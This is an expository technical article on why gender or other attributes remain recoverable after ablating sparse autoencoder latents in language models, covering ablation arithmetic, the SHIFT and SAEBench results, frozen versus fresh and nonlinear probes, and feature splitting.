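# Residual leakage of a removed attribute after sparse autoencoder feature ablation

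## What ablating a sparse autoencoder feature removes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of many components, only a few of which are active on any given input. Researchers use SAEs to study what a model represents and to edit it. To remove an unwanted attribute, such as the gender of the person a text describes, they switch off the components that seem to represent it and let the rest of the computation run. They hope this stops the model, or a classifier built on it, from using the attribute, but often it doesn't. Residual leakage is the information about the attribute that can still be recovered after the edit, and most of its causes follow from simple arithmetic about what the edit subtracts.

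### Activations, directions and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers, called activations, for each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Several layers can add related information, so a model may hold a person's gender in the stream in more than one form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also uses this additive description but calls it an approximation,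 because it folds most of the rescaling between layers into neighbouring steps.

The individual numbers in the vector usually mean little on their own. Interpretability researchers mostly work from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which an activation is approximately a weighted sum of directions, with one direction for each property of the text and a weight for how strongly the text has it. The hypothesis may not fit every concept. Days and months, for instance, seem to lie on circles.

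Models also appear to represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it is possible only if some directions overlap. In one example from Shi and colleagues, three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so a readout along any of them also picks up minus half of whatever the other two carry. A direction for gender can therefore overlap with directions for other concepts.

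### How the autoencoder divides an activation

Write h for the activation at one token. The SAE encodes h into a code f and then decodes f into a rebuilt activation ĥ:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Whatever the rebuilding misses is the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ.

The matrices W and the offsets b come from training, and σ is a simple nonlinearity, typically one that turns negative numbers into zero. The code is much longer than h. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, with codes 64 times as long as h. Each entry f_i is the activation of one latent, and column i of W_dec is that latent's decoder direction, d_i. The rebuilt activation is therefore the sum ĥ = Σ f_i d_i + b_dec. Many papers call the latents "features". Shi and colleagues sensibly avoid that word, since we don't know in advance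 whether a latent matches any feature of the model.

Nobody tells the SAE about gender. Training minimises two quantities at once, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the total size of the code, and it pushes most latents to zero. Increasing α leaves fewer latents active, which makes the code easier to interpret but loses more information. Some newer designs set the number of active latents directly, but the trade-off remains.

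Developers usually report the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as a curve. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, mainly reports the average number of active latents and how much the language model's loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses much the same measures for Qwen3-1.7B. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, argues that a good curve is necessary but not sufficient.

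The curve is a poor guide for erasing an attribute. Squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ a lot from how much the model depends on it. Leaving a faint gender signal out of the reconstructed activation adds little error, even if a classifier relies on that signal. Training also doesn't require gender to occupy a single latent. It may be split among several more specific latents (feature splitting), or a narrower latent may carry it while the general one stays inactive (feature absorption).

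### Two ways to ablate

Suppose a researcher has picked a set S of latents to remove. One option is to set them to zero in the code, decode, and pass on the edited reconstruction:

h′ = Σ f_i d_i + b_dec, summing over the latents outside S

The other is to take the original activation and subtract only what the chosen latents contributed:

h′ = h − Σ f_i d_i, summing over the latents in S

The two results differ by exactly e. Passing on the reconstruction throws the error away, and subtracting keeps it.

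Subtraction is common in recent work. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines ablation this way, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) also keeps the error term. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes it so that applying the SAE does not itself change the model's output. When S is empty, subtraction leaves the model unchanged, but passing on the reconstruction still alters it. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model when they removed the residual-stream errors from their circuits.

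*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) directly compares keeping the SAE's error, e, with dropping it, in an image generator after an edit meant to make it forget cats. The experimenters added an SAE direction rather than deleting one, to see whether the concept would come back, and deliberately worsened the SAE, lowering its explained variance from 78% to 47%. Recovery stayed between 0.77 and 0.89 when they kept the error. When they dropped it, recovery was 0.36 for the worst SAE and 0.70 to 0.95 for SAEs explaining at least 66% of the variance. Results obtained without the error therefore partly reflect the quality of the SAE. But keeping the error can make erasure less complete, because any information e holds about the attribute passes through unchanged.

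The effect of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces f_i. Zero ablation sets f_i to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average r_i over some reference texts, which adds (r_i − f_i) d_i to the activation. Zero can be an unusual value for a latent that is nearly always on, and the average is closer to what later layers normally receive. Marks and colleagues used zero ablation in SHIFT, their procedure for removing gender cues from a profession classifier, and mean ablation when they tested circuits for grammar.

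The reference texts used to compute the average need to be chosen carefully. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) applies mean ablation to whole activations instead of latents. It averages over 200 trials, 50 from each of four kinds of outcome, so that the replacement does not favour one answer. Using separate averages for women and men would preserve the difference that ablation is meant to remove.

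### Splitting a score into shares

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. A linear probe has a vector of weights w and gives each activation the score w·h, plus a constant that makes no difference here. Since h = Σ f_i d_i + b_dec + e, the score breaks up as

w·h = Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·b_dec + w·e

There is no approximation in this. The error is by definition whatever the SAE missed, so the terms have to add up. (Tiwari and colleagues use a shorter, approximate form without the last two terms.)

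Now average the score over people with the attribute, do the same for people without it, and subtract. Write Δ for a difference in averages of this sort. The term w·b_dec is the same for everyone and cancels, which leaves

Δ(w·h) = Σ Δf_i (w·d_i) + w·Δe

So the gap between the groups splits exactly into a share for each latent and a share for the error. A latent's share is the difference in its activation between the two groups, multiplied by how far its direction points along the probe's weights. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) ranks latents by this product to choose which ones to ablate. When a latent's share is negative, ablating it widens the gap.

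A latent's direction alone is a weak guide to whether ablating it will change the model's answer. Tiwari and colleagues ablated the 16 latents whose directions best matched the weights of a probe for true and false statements, and the model's answer flipped on 6.1% of statements. When they also used activations to choose the latents, ablating 16 flipped the answer on 17.6%.

Here is an invented example. A probe scores biographies for gender, and women score 4.4 higher than men on average.

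| Component | Difference in mean activation | w·d_i | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for "she" and "her" | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Latent for women's first names | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Latent for family words | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Latent for women's colleges | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Latent for nursing | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 4.4 |

The pronoun latent, the obvious one to ablate, contributes 2.4 to the gap. The four weaker latents together contribute 1.1, and the reconstruction error contributes 0.9. Ablating the pronoun latent therefore leaves a gap of 2.0 if the researcher keeps the error and 1.1 if they drop it.

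Dropping the error reduces the gap from 4.4 to 3.5 even when no latents are ablated, so the effect of ablation without the error should be measured from 3.5. When the error is kept, ablating all five latents still leaves a gap of 0.9, and no choice of latents can reduce it further.

How well the probe can still separate women from men at a gap of 2.0 depends on how widely the scores spread within each group. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, before and after the edit. The chance that a random woman outscores a random man, a measure called AUC, is then 0.94 for the original gap of 4.4, 0.76 for a gap of 2.0 and 0.65 for a gap of 1.1, where 0.5 would be guessing. Although the first edit removes more than half of the gap, the probe still ranks the pair correctly about three times in four.

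Zero and mean ablation leave the same gap between women's and men's average scores, because both give everyone the same value for the latent, but they shift the scores differently. If the pronoun latent averages 3.0 for women and 0 for men, zero ablation lowers women's average score by 2.4 and leaves men's unchanged, so a classifier with a fixed cutoff will label more people as men. Mean ablation over a balanced set sets the latent to 1.5 for everyone, which lowers women's average by 1.2 and raises men's by 1.2.

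### What counts as removal

Whether a small gap on one probe is enough depends on the goal. The least demanding goal is to stop one particular classifier from using the attribute. If that classifier is linear and reads the edited activation, its weights can serve as w, and the analysis above applies directly. The test data should be balanced so that gender is not correlated with the profession the classifier is meant to detect.

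Determining how an ablation changes the network's own behaviour requires measuring the network's output, because a linear probe predicts the change poorly. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how ablating a single latent would affect a model's answer. Predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases, while predictions from a linear probe did so in 17–35%. One reason is that a probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect from ablating a latent that never fires there.

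A stricter aim is that no linear probe can read the attribute, including one trained afresh on the edited activations. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing attributes with the help of labels, contains a proof of the exact condition: linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. For an ablation that keeps the error, this means that the vector

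Σ Δf_i d_i + Δe, summing over the latents outside S

has to be zero. A single probe measures this vector only along its own w. In the invented example, someone could ablate all five latents, drop the error and bring the old probe's gap to nothing. Other latents might still differ between women and men in directions at right angles to w, and a new probe could find them. I.e., zero on the old probe is one equation, while equal averages require one for every dimension of the activation.

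The strictest aim is that no probe of any kind can read the attribute. This requires statistical independence, meaning that the whole distribution of activations is the same for both groups. Equal averages are not enough. Suppose that along some direction all the men are at 0, half the women are at +1 and the other half are at −1. The averages are equal and a linear probe is no use, but a probe that squares the value separates the groups perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes equal averages from independence, and includes nonlinear probes in its tests for that reason.

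It is hard to make a representation statistically independent of a removed attribute. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train an encoder to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence step by step, while tracking how much useful information is lost. In their plots of biography data, women and men remain distinguishable within each profession after erasure with earlier nonlinear methods. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also finds that existing nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

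If a representation is independent of an attribute, no probe can recover the attribute from it. A linear classifier cannot use an attribute that no linear probe can recover from its input. But later layers in a network are nonlinear, so they may still use such an attribute. Only independence excludes this, and it must hold for the residual stream at all token positions jointly, because attention moves information between positions.

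## Measuring what is left: frozen classifiers, fresh probes and nonlinear probes

Researchers can try only some of the possible probes on ablated activations, and how much leakage they find depends heavily on which ones they pick. They train a frozen probe before the ablation and apply it unchanged afterwards. They train a fresh probe on the ablated activations and test it on held-out examples. Much of the evidence that SAE ablation works comes from frozen probes or something close to them. But after the same ablation, a frozen probe can perform at chance while a fresh one is right nearly three times in four.

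### The SHIFT experiment

The benchmarks in this area grew out of SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. Marks and colleagues tried it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They used the worst case for training, in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get a perfect score by learning either profession or gender. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

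The classifier was a linear head on Pythia-70M's residual stream, taken at the end of the second-to-last layer and averaged over all the tokens of a biography. The experimenters then searched SAEs from many places in the network for the latents that most affected the classifier's accuracy, which gave a circuit of 67. They looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One of these fires on female-related words in biographies of women and makes the model more likely to produce words like "husband" and "née". They set all 55 to zero. They never used labels that separate gender from profession.

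After the ablation, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Retraining the linear head on the ablated activations, with the same one-sided training data, brought accuracy to 93.1% and agreement with gender to 52.0%. For comparison, an "oracle" classifier trained on balanced data scored 93.0% and 49.4%.

The choice of latents clearly mattered, since zeroing 55 random ones left accuracy at 61.8% on profession and 87.5% on gender. Using the balanced labels to pick the 55 latents did no better than human judgement, with 88.5% on profession and 54.3% on gender. Picking 55 individual neurons the same way did much worse, with 75.5% on profession and 73.2% on gender.

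### What the gender figure counts

The gender figure compares the profession classifier's answers with the gender labels, counting "nurse" as a guess of "woman" and "professor" as a guess of "man". It does not come from a probe trained to find gender.

Because the four test groups are equal in size, the two figures can be taken apart. Let S be the average accuracy on male professors and female nurses, the groups that fit the training data, and let T be the average accuracy on the other two groups. In percentages,

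profession = (S + T)/2

gender = 50 + (S − T)/2

The second line holds because the correct answer matches the gender stereotype in the first pair of groups and contradicts it in the second. Before the ablation, S was about 99 and T about 25. Afterwards they were about 93 and 85, and with the new head 95 and 91. The penalty for being a male nurse or a female professor therefore fell from roughly 75 percentage points to 8, and to 4 with the new head. This large improvement may be enough for someone who only wants a fairer profession classifier.

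But a perfect profession classifier, a coin toss and a classifier that always answers "nurse" all score 50. The score measures how unevenly the errors are distributed, not whether someone could still read gender from the activations.

A model can rely less on an attribute even when the attribute is still readable from it. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B, which reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions but preserved its accuracy at recognising demographics from names. They intended this result, but it would be a failure if the goal were to remove gender from the model.

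### What retraining the head adds

The retrained figure is better evidence of removal than the first figure. The new head learned from data in which gender predicted the label perfectly, so it could have used any gender information that survived the ablation, but it mostly didn't.

A gender probe would not necessarily score 52.0%, because the head was trained to predict profession and the activations still held strong cues to profession. When a strong cue and a weak cue both predict the label, a linear classifier gives the weak one a small weight.

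An idealised calculation illustrates how much this can hide. Suppose that two independent signals remain after the ablation, one for profession and one for gender, and that each is normally distributed within its groups with a standard deviation of 1. The two professions are 3.15 apart on the first signal, and the two genders are 1.0 apart on the second. The best linear head for the one-sided training data weights each signal in proportion to its separation. On the balanced test it scores 93.1% on profession and 52.0% on gender, the same figures as in the Pythia experiment. A fresh probe trained to find gender in those activations would be right 69% of the time.

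Real activations are messier than this calculation assumes, and sampling noise could explain part of a gap as small as 4 points. The calculation shows that the retrained head's score is compatible with a fairly large leak, but not that Pythia leaked this much. The result suggests that the remaining gender signal was much weaker than the remaining profession signal.

Another reason for caution is that the task is too easy, according to the AI Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*. Zeroing only the ten latents right after the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token, gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% for the worst of the four groups. Zeroing all 55 latents gave 88.5% and 76.0%, while zeroing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of the gender cue in this dataset therefore seems to come from particular words.

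The post also reports a test without the SAE. Pronouns, possessives and gendered honorifics were deleted from the text, and a probe trained on an early layer with the one-sided data scored 93.7% on the balanced test. But these deletions leave other signs of gender. One sample biography describes a nurse manager called Alison as "the mother of two", and a gender probe could still use both "Alison" and "mother". A classifier can therefore reach about 93% on balanced data while gender is still easy to read from many of its inputs, so the retrained head's accuracy does not by itself show that gender was removed.

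### The same test on larger models

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B and extended it to Gemma-2-9B. They used it as a comparison for their own method, which needs less compute. All figures are percentages on the balanced test.

| Model and edit | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
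| Pythia-70M, SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-70M, SHIFT and new head | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, unedited | 69.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT | 72.8 | 51.6 | 43.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT and new head | 94.2 | 52.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unedited | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT and new head | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |

Judged by gender accuracy alone, plain SHIFT worked better on Gemma-2-2B than on Pythia. But the resulting classifier was poor, with only 72.8% accuracy on profession and less than 50% in the worst group. An earlier run on Gemma-2-2B gave similar results, with 76.0% on profession, 51.5% on gender and 50.0% in the worst group.

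Splitting the figures as before gives an S of about 74 and a T of about 71. The classifier was only slightly more accurate on the stereotypical groups, but it did badly on both pairs. With the pairs so close and one group at 43.7%, some other group must be doing very well. The classifier had probably started predicting one profession far too often, which zero ablation can easily cause when the cutoff stays fixed. Retraining the head, which sets a new cutoff as well as new weights, raised profession accuracy to 94.2% and worst-group accuracy to 92.4%, so the information about profession had survived the ablation.

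The paper's gender column seems to measure how often the classifier's answers match gender. Its caption instead describes how predictable gender is from the predictor's representation, which would be a direct measurement of leakage. The caption can't be right for the SHIFT rows on Pythia, because they repeat to the decimal the numbers of Marks and colleagues, which score the classifier's answers. It doesn't fit the oracle's entry for Gemma-2-2B either. The oracle reads the same unedited activations from which the biased classifier matched gender 79.5% of the time, so gender must be at least that predictable from them. Yet the oracle's entry is 50.2%, which makes sense as agreement between its answers and gender. It is safer to read the SHIFT figures for Gemma the same way, so they too leave open how much gender remains in the activations.

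### Benchmark scores that rely on frozen probes

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality, called spurious correlation removal (SCR). They train a linear classifier on one-sided data, zero some latents, and then test the same classifier on balanced data. The score is

SCR = (A_abl − A_base)/(A_oracle − A_base)

A_base and A_abl are the biased classifier's accuracy on the intended label, such as profession, before and after the ablation. The classifier stays frozen throughout. A_oracle is the accuracy of a separate probe trained on the intended label. A score of 0 means the ablation didn't help, and 1 means it helped as much as training on the intended label.

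There are two ways to choose which latents to ablate. One ranks them by their effect on the biased classifier and uses a language model to discard those related to the intended label. The other ranks them by their effect on a probe trained to detect the unwanted attribute, which is faster because it doesn't need a language model.

With the SHIFT results, this formula gives 0.86 for Pythia-70M but only 0.13 for Gemma-2-2B in the rerun. With a retrained head, the Gemma score would be 0.96. A low SCR can therefore mean either that the classifier still relies on gender or that the edit has damaged it in some other way. On Gemma it was mostly damage, since the advantage of the stereotypical groups had almost disappeared. In either case, SCR doesn't measure how much gender information a fresh probe would find.

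The second benchmark, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), needs no one-sided data. Take a dataset with several classes, such as five professions, and train one linear probe for each on the unedited activations. These probes then stay frozen. Next, zero the latents that contribute most to the probe for class i, and write D_ij for the resulting drop in accuracy of the probe for class j. As *SAEBench* describes it, a good SAE should make the targeted probe worse and leave the others alone. The score amounts to

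TPP = average of D_ii − average of D_ij over all pairs with i ≠ j

If targeted probes lose 25 percentage points on average and the other probes lose 2, the score is 0.23. The 2024 version of the formula used maxima instead of averages.

*SAEBench* presents SCR and TPP as tests of completeness, meaning whether a few latents capture all of a concept, and of isolation, meaning whether different concepts use different latents. TPP is a reasonable test of isolation but a weaker test of completeness, because it uses the same probe to choose the latents and to measure the effect of ablating them. The ablation removes the latents that contribute most to that probe's score, so the probe's accuracy falls about as far as the number of ablated latents allows. If the concept is also represented along another direction, TPP doesn't detect it.

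*SAEBench* argues for zero ablation on the grounds that a concept's influence disappears completely only when the researcher has found all the latents that represent it. Even if this is true, a frozen probe performing at chance doesn't necessarily mean that the researcher has found them all.

### Why frozen and fresh probes disagree

Suppose a probe gives each activation a score, and the scores average +3 for people with the attribute and −3 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With a cutoff at 0, the probe is right 99.9% of the time. A researcher then zeroes a latent that had been adding 4.8 to every score in the first group and nothing to those in the second. The first group's average falls to −1.8.

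After the ablation, nearly everyone falls below the cutoff. The frozen probe still classifies 99.9% of the second group correctly but only 3.6% of the first, so its overall accuracy is about 52%. By that measure, the ablation looks nearly perfect.

The groups are still 1.2 standard deviations apart, however. A fresh probe only has to move the cutoff to −2.4, halfway between them, to be right about 73% of the time. Both the fresh and frozen probes have an AUC of 0.80, because AUC does not depend on the cutoff. Reporting AUC next to accuracy would therefore have revealed this leak without any retraining.

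Mean ablation over a balanced set leaves the same gap between the groups but puts them at +0.6 and −0.6, so the old cutoff of 0 is still the best one. The frozen probe now scores 73% instead of 52% only because a different value replaced the latent.

A fresh probe can use other directions as well as move the cutoff. Say the two groups also differ by 1.6 standard deviations along a second, independent direction that the original probe did not use. That probe would have lost almost no accuracy by leaving it out, since the first direction already separated 99.9% of people. After the ablation, the second direction separates the groups better than the first. A fresh probe that combines them gets a separation of √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0, for an accuracy of 84% and an AUC of 0.92. The frozen probe's AUC is still 0.80, so here it also understates the leak.

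A frozen probe is still the right test when the goal is only to stop one particular classifier from using the attribute, which was SHIFT's original purpose. It is unsuitable when someone might retrain the classifier, or when the claim is that the attribute is gone.

### Nonlinear probes and fragile information

Fresh linear probes can also miss information, because they only detect differences between group averages. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) give an example in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a toy network rather than an ablated SAE. The network compresses 16 inputs into 4 hidden units and then reconstructs the inputs. The researchers trained it to stop outputting one of them, B. Each input is present one time in ten, independently of the others, so they knew exactly what B contributed to the hidden units.

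In one version, they kept the weights leading into the hidden units fixed and trained only the output side. They started with a case in which B shared a direction with another input but pointed the opposite way. The output for B went almost silent, and its AUC for detecting B fell from 0.85 to 0.50, while a linear probe on the hidden units still got 0.87. Restoring only the output's offset to its old value raised the output's AUC to 0.82. The hidden units still carried the signal, but a cutoff hid it at the output. A frozen probe can miss remaining information for the same reason.

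They then let the weights into the hidden units change as well, and trained the network only on its other 15 outputs. B's contribution shrank to about an eightieth of its former size, apparently because it had been interfering with the other inputs. When they repeated the training with B always absent, its contribution didn't shrink at all. After the shrinkage, a fresh linear probe detected B at about chance level, with an AUC of 0.51.

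Samanta and colleagues could still detect the attribute with a more flexible probe, gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small yes-or-no rules. The trees' AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.93 before the suppression. It fell to 0.51 after they added random noise to the hidden units, equal to 10% of the units' typical size before suppression. In the original network, the same noise lowered the AUC only from 0.931 to 0.915.

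The design of the experiment suggests that most of this faint signal comes from examples in which the 15 other inputs are all absent. Each is absent nine times in ten, so this happens in about 21% of examples. The hidden units are then exactly zero if B is absent and very slightly off zero if B is present, so a rule such as "is this number above zero?" can detect B however small the difference is. Detecting B perfectly in those examples and guessing in the rest would give an AUC of about 0.68, not far from the trees' 0.72. This is an inference from the set-up, not a measurement, but it would explain why a little noise destroys the signal.

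Whether such fragile information matters depends on what might use it. The later layers of a trained network learned to respond to the attribute at its normal strength, so they probably can't do much with a signal eighty times weaker that disappears under slight noise. The background in language-model activations is also seldom exactly zero. Such a leak is probably harmless if the aim is to change what the model does now.

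Residual leakage matters more if someone may train the network further, since training can amplify it. It also matters for privacy, because an attacker with stored activations can train any probe on them. An AUC of 0.72 also refutes a claim that the attribute has been erased.

The 10% noise level is somewhat arbitrary, and Samanta and colleagues describe it as a stress test, not a model of naturally occurring noise. It would be more useful to measure AUC at several noise levels and compare it with the model's own performance at each. Later layers could plausibly use a leak that is still detectable at the highest noise level the model can tolerate, but a leak that disappears at much lower levels is much less concerning.

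### A test procedure

A fresh gender probe needs balanced examples for both training and testing. In SHIFT's training set, profession predicts gender perfectly, so a "gender" probe could score 100% by detecting only profession. The researcher should choose the latents on one set of texts, train the probes on a second, tune their settings on a third and test them on a fourth, with no person appearing in more than one set. The test set also needs to be large. On 1,000 examples, a probe that guesses at random will score between roughly 47% and 53% in 95% of cases, so a score of 52% can't be distinguished from chance.

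The next step is to train at least two fresh probes, one linear and one nonlinear, such as boosted trees or a small neural network. Each probe's score is only a lower bound on what is recoverable, so the highest score is the tightest bound. The probes should read the activations in the same form as the rest of the system will. SHIFT's classifier read an average over all tokens, which may hide a cue that is strong on just a few of them, whereas attention in later layers reads tokens one by one. The frozen probe's accuracy is worth reporting too, because a large gap between frozen and fresh scores means that the edit mainly moved the activations away from the patterns the frozen probe had learned to detect.

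The scores mean little without controls. The numbers below are invented, for an edit that passes on the SAE's reconstruction and drops the error.

| Input to the fresh probes | Linear AUC | Nonlinear AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited activations | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, nothing ablated | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, 20 random latents ablated | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, 20 gender latents ablated | 0.78 | 0.86 |
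| Reconstruction, 20 gender latents ablated, labels shuffled | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The probe's score on the unedited activations is the ceiling. A probe that does badly even there is too weak to measure the edit's effect. Reconstruction alone is the baseline for the ablation. Here it lowered the linear probe's score by 0.02, and the ablation lowered it by a further 0.19. If the score for reconstruction alone, in the second row, had been 0.80, nearly all of the apparent erasure would have come from a poor SAE. An edit that keeps the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't need this row.

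Ablating 20 random latents tests whether removing any 20 would have done the same, but the chosen latents can easily pass this test by accident, because zeroing a latent that never fires changes nothing. In the residual-stream SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, only 22% to 45% of latents, depending on the layer, fired at least once in a sample of 512 tokens. A fair comparison uses random latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones.

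The last control is to shuffle the gender labels among the texts, then train and test the probes again from scratch. The probes should now do no better than chance. If they score higher, something has leaked between the training and test texts, such as two biographies of the same person. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how far scores vary from 0.5 by chance, and that range is a better baseline for detecting a small leak than 0.5 itself. A LEACE edit fitted on the training texts provides a reference point for the linear column. LEACE is designed to remove all linearly readable information, so its score shows how close such a method gets to the chance range on new data.

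In this invented case, the ablation had a real and specific effect, but the gender of the people described is still easy to recover. The frozen probe might well have scored 52%.

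## One attribute spread over many latents

When gender is still readable after an ablation, the simplest explanation is that the researcher ablated too few latents. SAEs often divide one attribute among many latents, and the usual selection methods find the strongest ones and miss the rest. Ablating more latents removes more of the attribute but also removes information the researcher wanted to keep.

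### Why concepts split

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, when they compared SAEs of different sizes. One of their examples was base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A single base64 latent in a small SAE became three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text (recounted in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

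The pressure towards sparsity can produce splits like this. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn one latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and have length 1, two separate latents need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct a blue square, while one latent along the diagonal needs only √2, or about 1.4. The single latent gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty.

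However, the larger SAE no longer has a latent for blue. Removing blue means ablating three latents, each of which also encodes a shape. Removing gender would pose the same problem in an SAE with separate latents for female nurses and female professors. Ablating only one would leave gender readable in the other profession, and ablating both would also remove information about profession.

Leask and colleagues tested how latents change as SAEs get larger by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, mainly a series for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing that information. Others duplicated what it already had, and some of these resembled several of its latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square". The researchers also trained another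 SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

They concluded that no dictionary size gives the one correct list of a model's concepts, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Neither a very small nor a very large SAE suits erasure well. A small SAE may have no latent for some gender cues, which then stay in the reconstruction error, while a large one may spread those cues over more latents than anyone will ablate.

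### Detecting a split

In a 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues looked for a latent that fires on tokens starting with the letter L and found two, one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L". Ablating only one would leave the other in place.

They detect such splits with k-sparse probes. They first fit a linear probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, then train a new probe on only the k latents with the largest weights. They score the new probe by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the attribute) and recall (the share of tokens with the attribute that are flagged). If going from k to k+1 latents raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. F1 jumped between one latent and two for L but stayed roughly constant for N. Splitting was more common in the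 sparser SAEs they tested.

The 0.03 threshold came from inspecting examples in which real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. It works for large pieces of a concept but can miss small ones. Suppose one latent fires on 95% of the relevant tokens and never on others, and a second fires only on the remaining 5%. F1 is 0.974 with the first latent and 1 with both. The increase of 0.026 is below the threshold, so the test detects no split, even though ablating only the first latent would leave the concept intact on 5% of the relevant tokens.

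K-sparse probing can also miss redundant latents. If two latents carry the same information, adding the second to the probe doesn't improve it, but ablating only the first leaves the information in the second. The probe measures how few latents are enough to read a concept, whereas erasure requires finding every latent from which someone could read it.

Probe accuracy also doesn't measure what the latents add to the activation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE, so that each latent fired on the same texts but added the wrong direction. Five-latent probes scored 85.7%, compared with 85.8% for the original decoder. Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which depends on what ablation removes, fell from 0.21 to zero.

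### Good reconstruction with scattered information

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without keeping an attribute in a few latents. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain why with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty. The columns of its decoder matrix W have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Its code is z = Wᵀh and its reconstruction is WWᵀh. Now replace W with W′ = WQ, where Q is a rotation, so that QQᵀ = I. Then

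W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Every reconstruction is exactly the same as before. The code is now z′ = Qᵀz, but a linear probe on the full code can perform just as well, because weights Qᵀa on the new code give the same score as weights a on the old one. However, the individual units can hold very different information.

Suppose women and men differ by 4 on average on one unit and not at all on the others, and that the units are uncorrelated within each group, with a standard deviation of 1. Ablating that unit removes the difference completely. A rotation could instead spread the difference over 16 units, with a gap of 1 on each. Ablating one of them reduces the overall separation only from 4 to √15, or 3.9, and ablating 12 of the 16 still leaves a separation of 2. A newly trained linear probe would have an AUC of 0.998 before any ablation and 0.92 after ablation of the 12 units.

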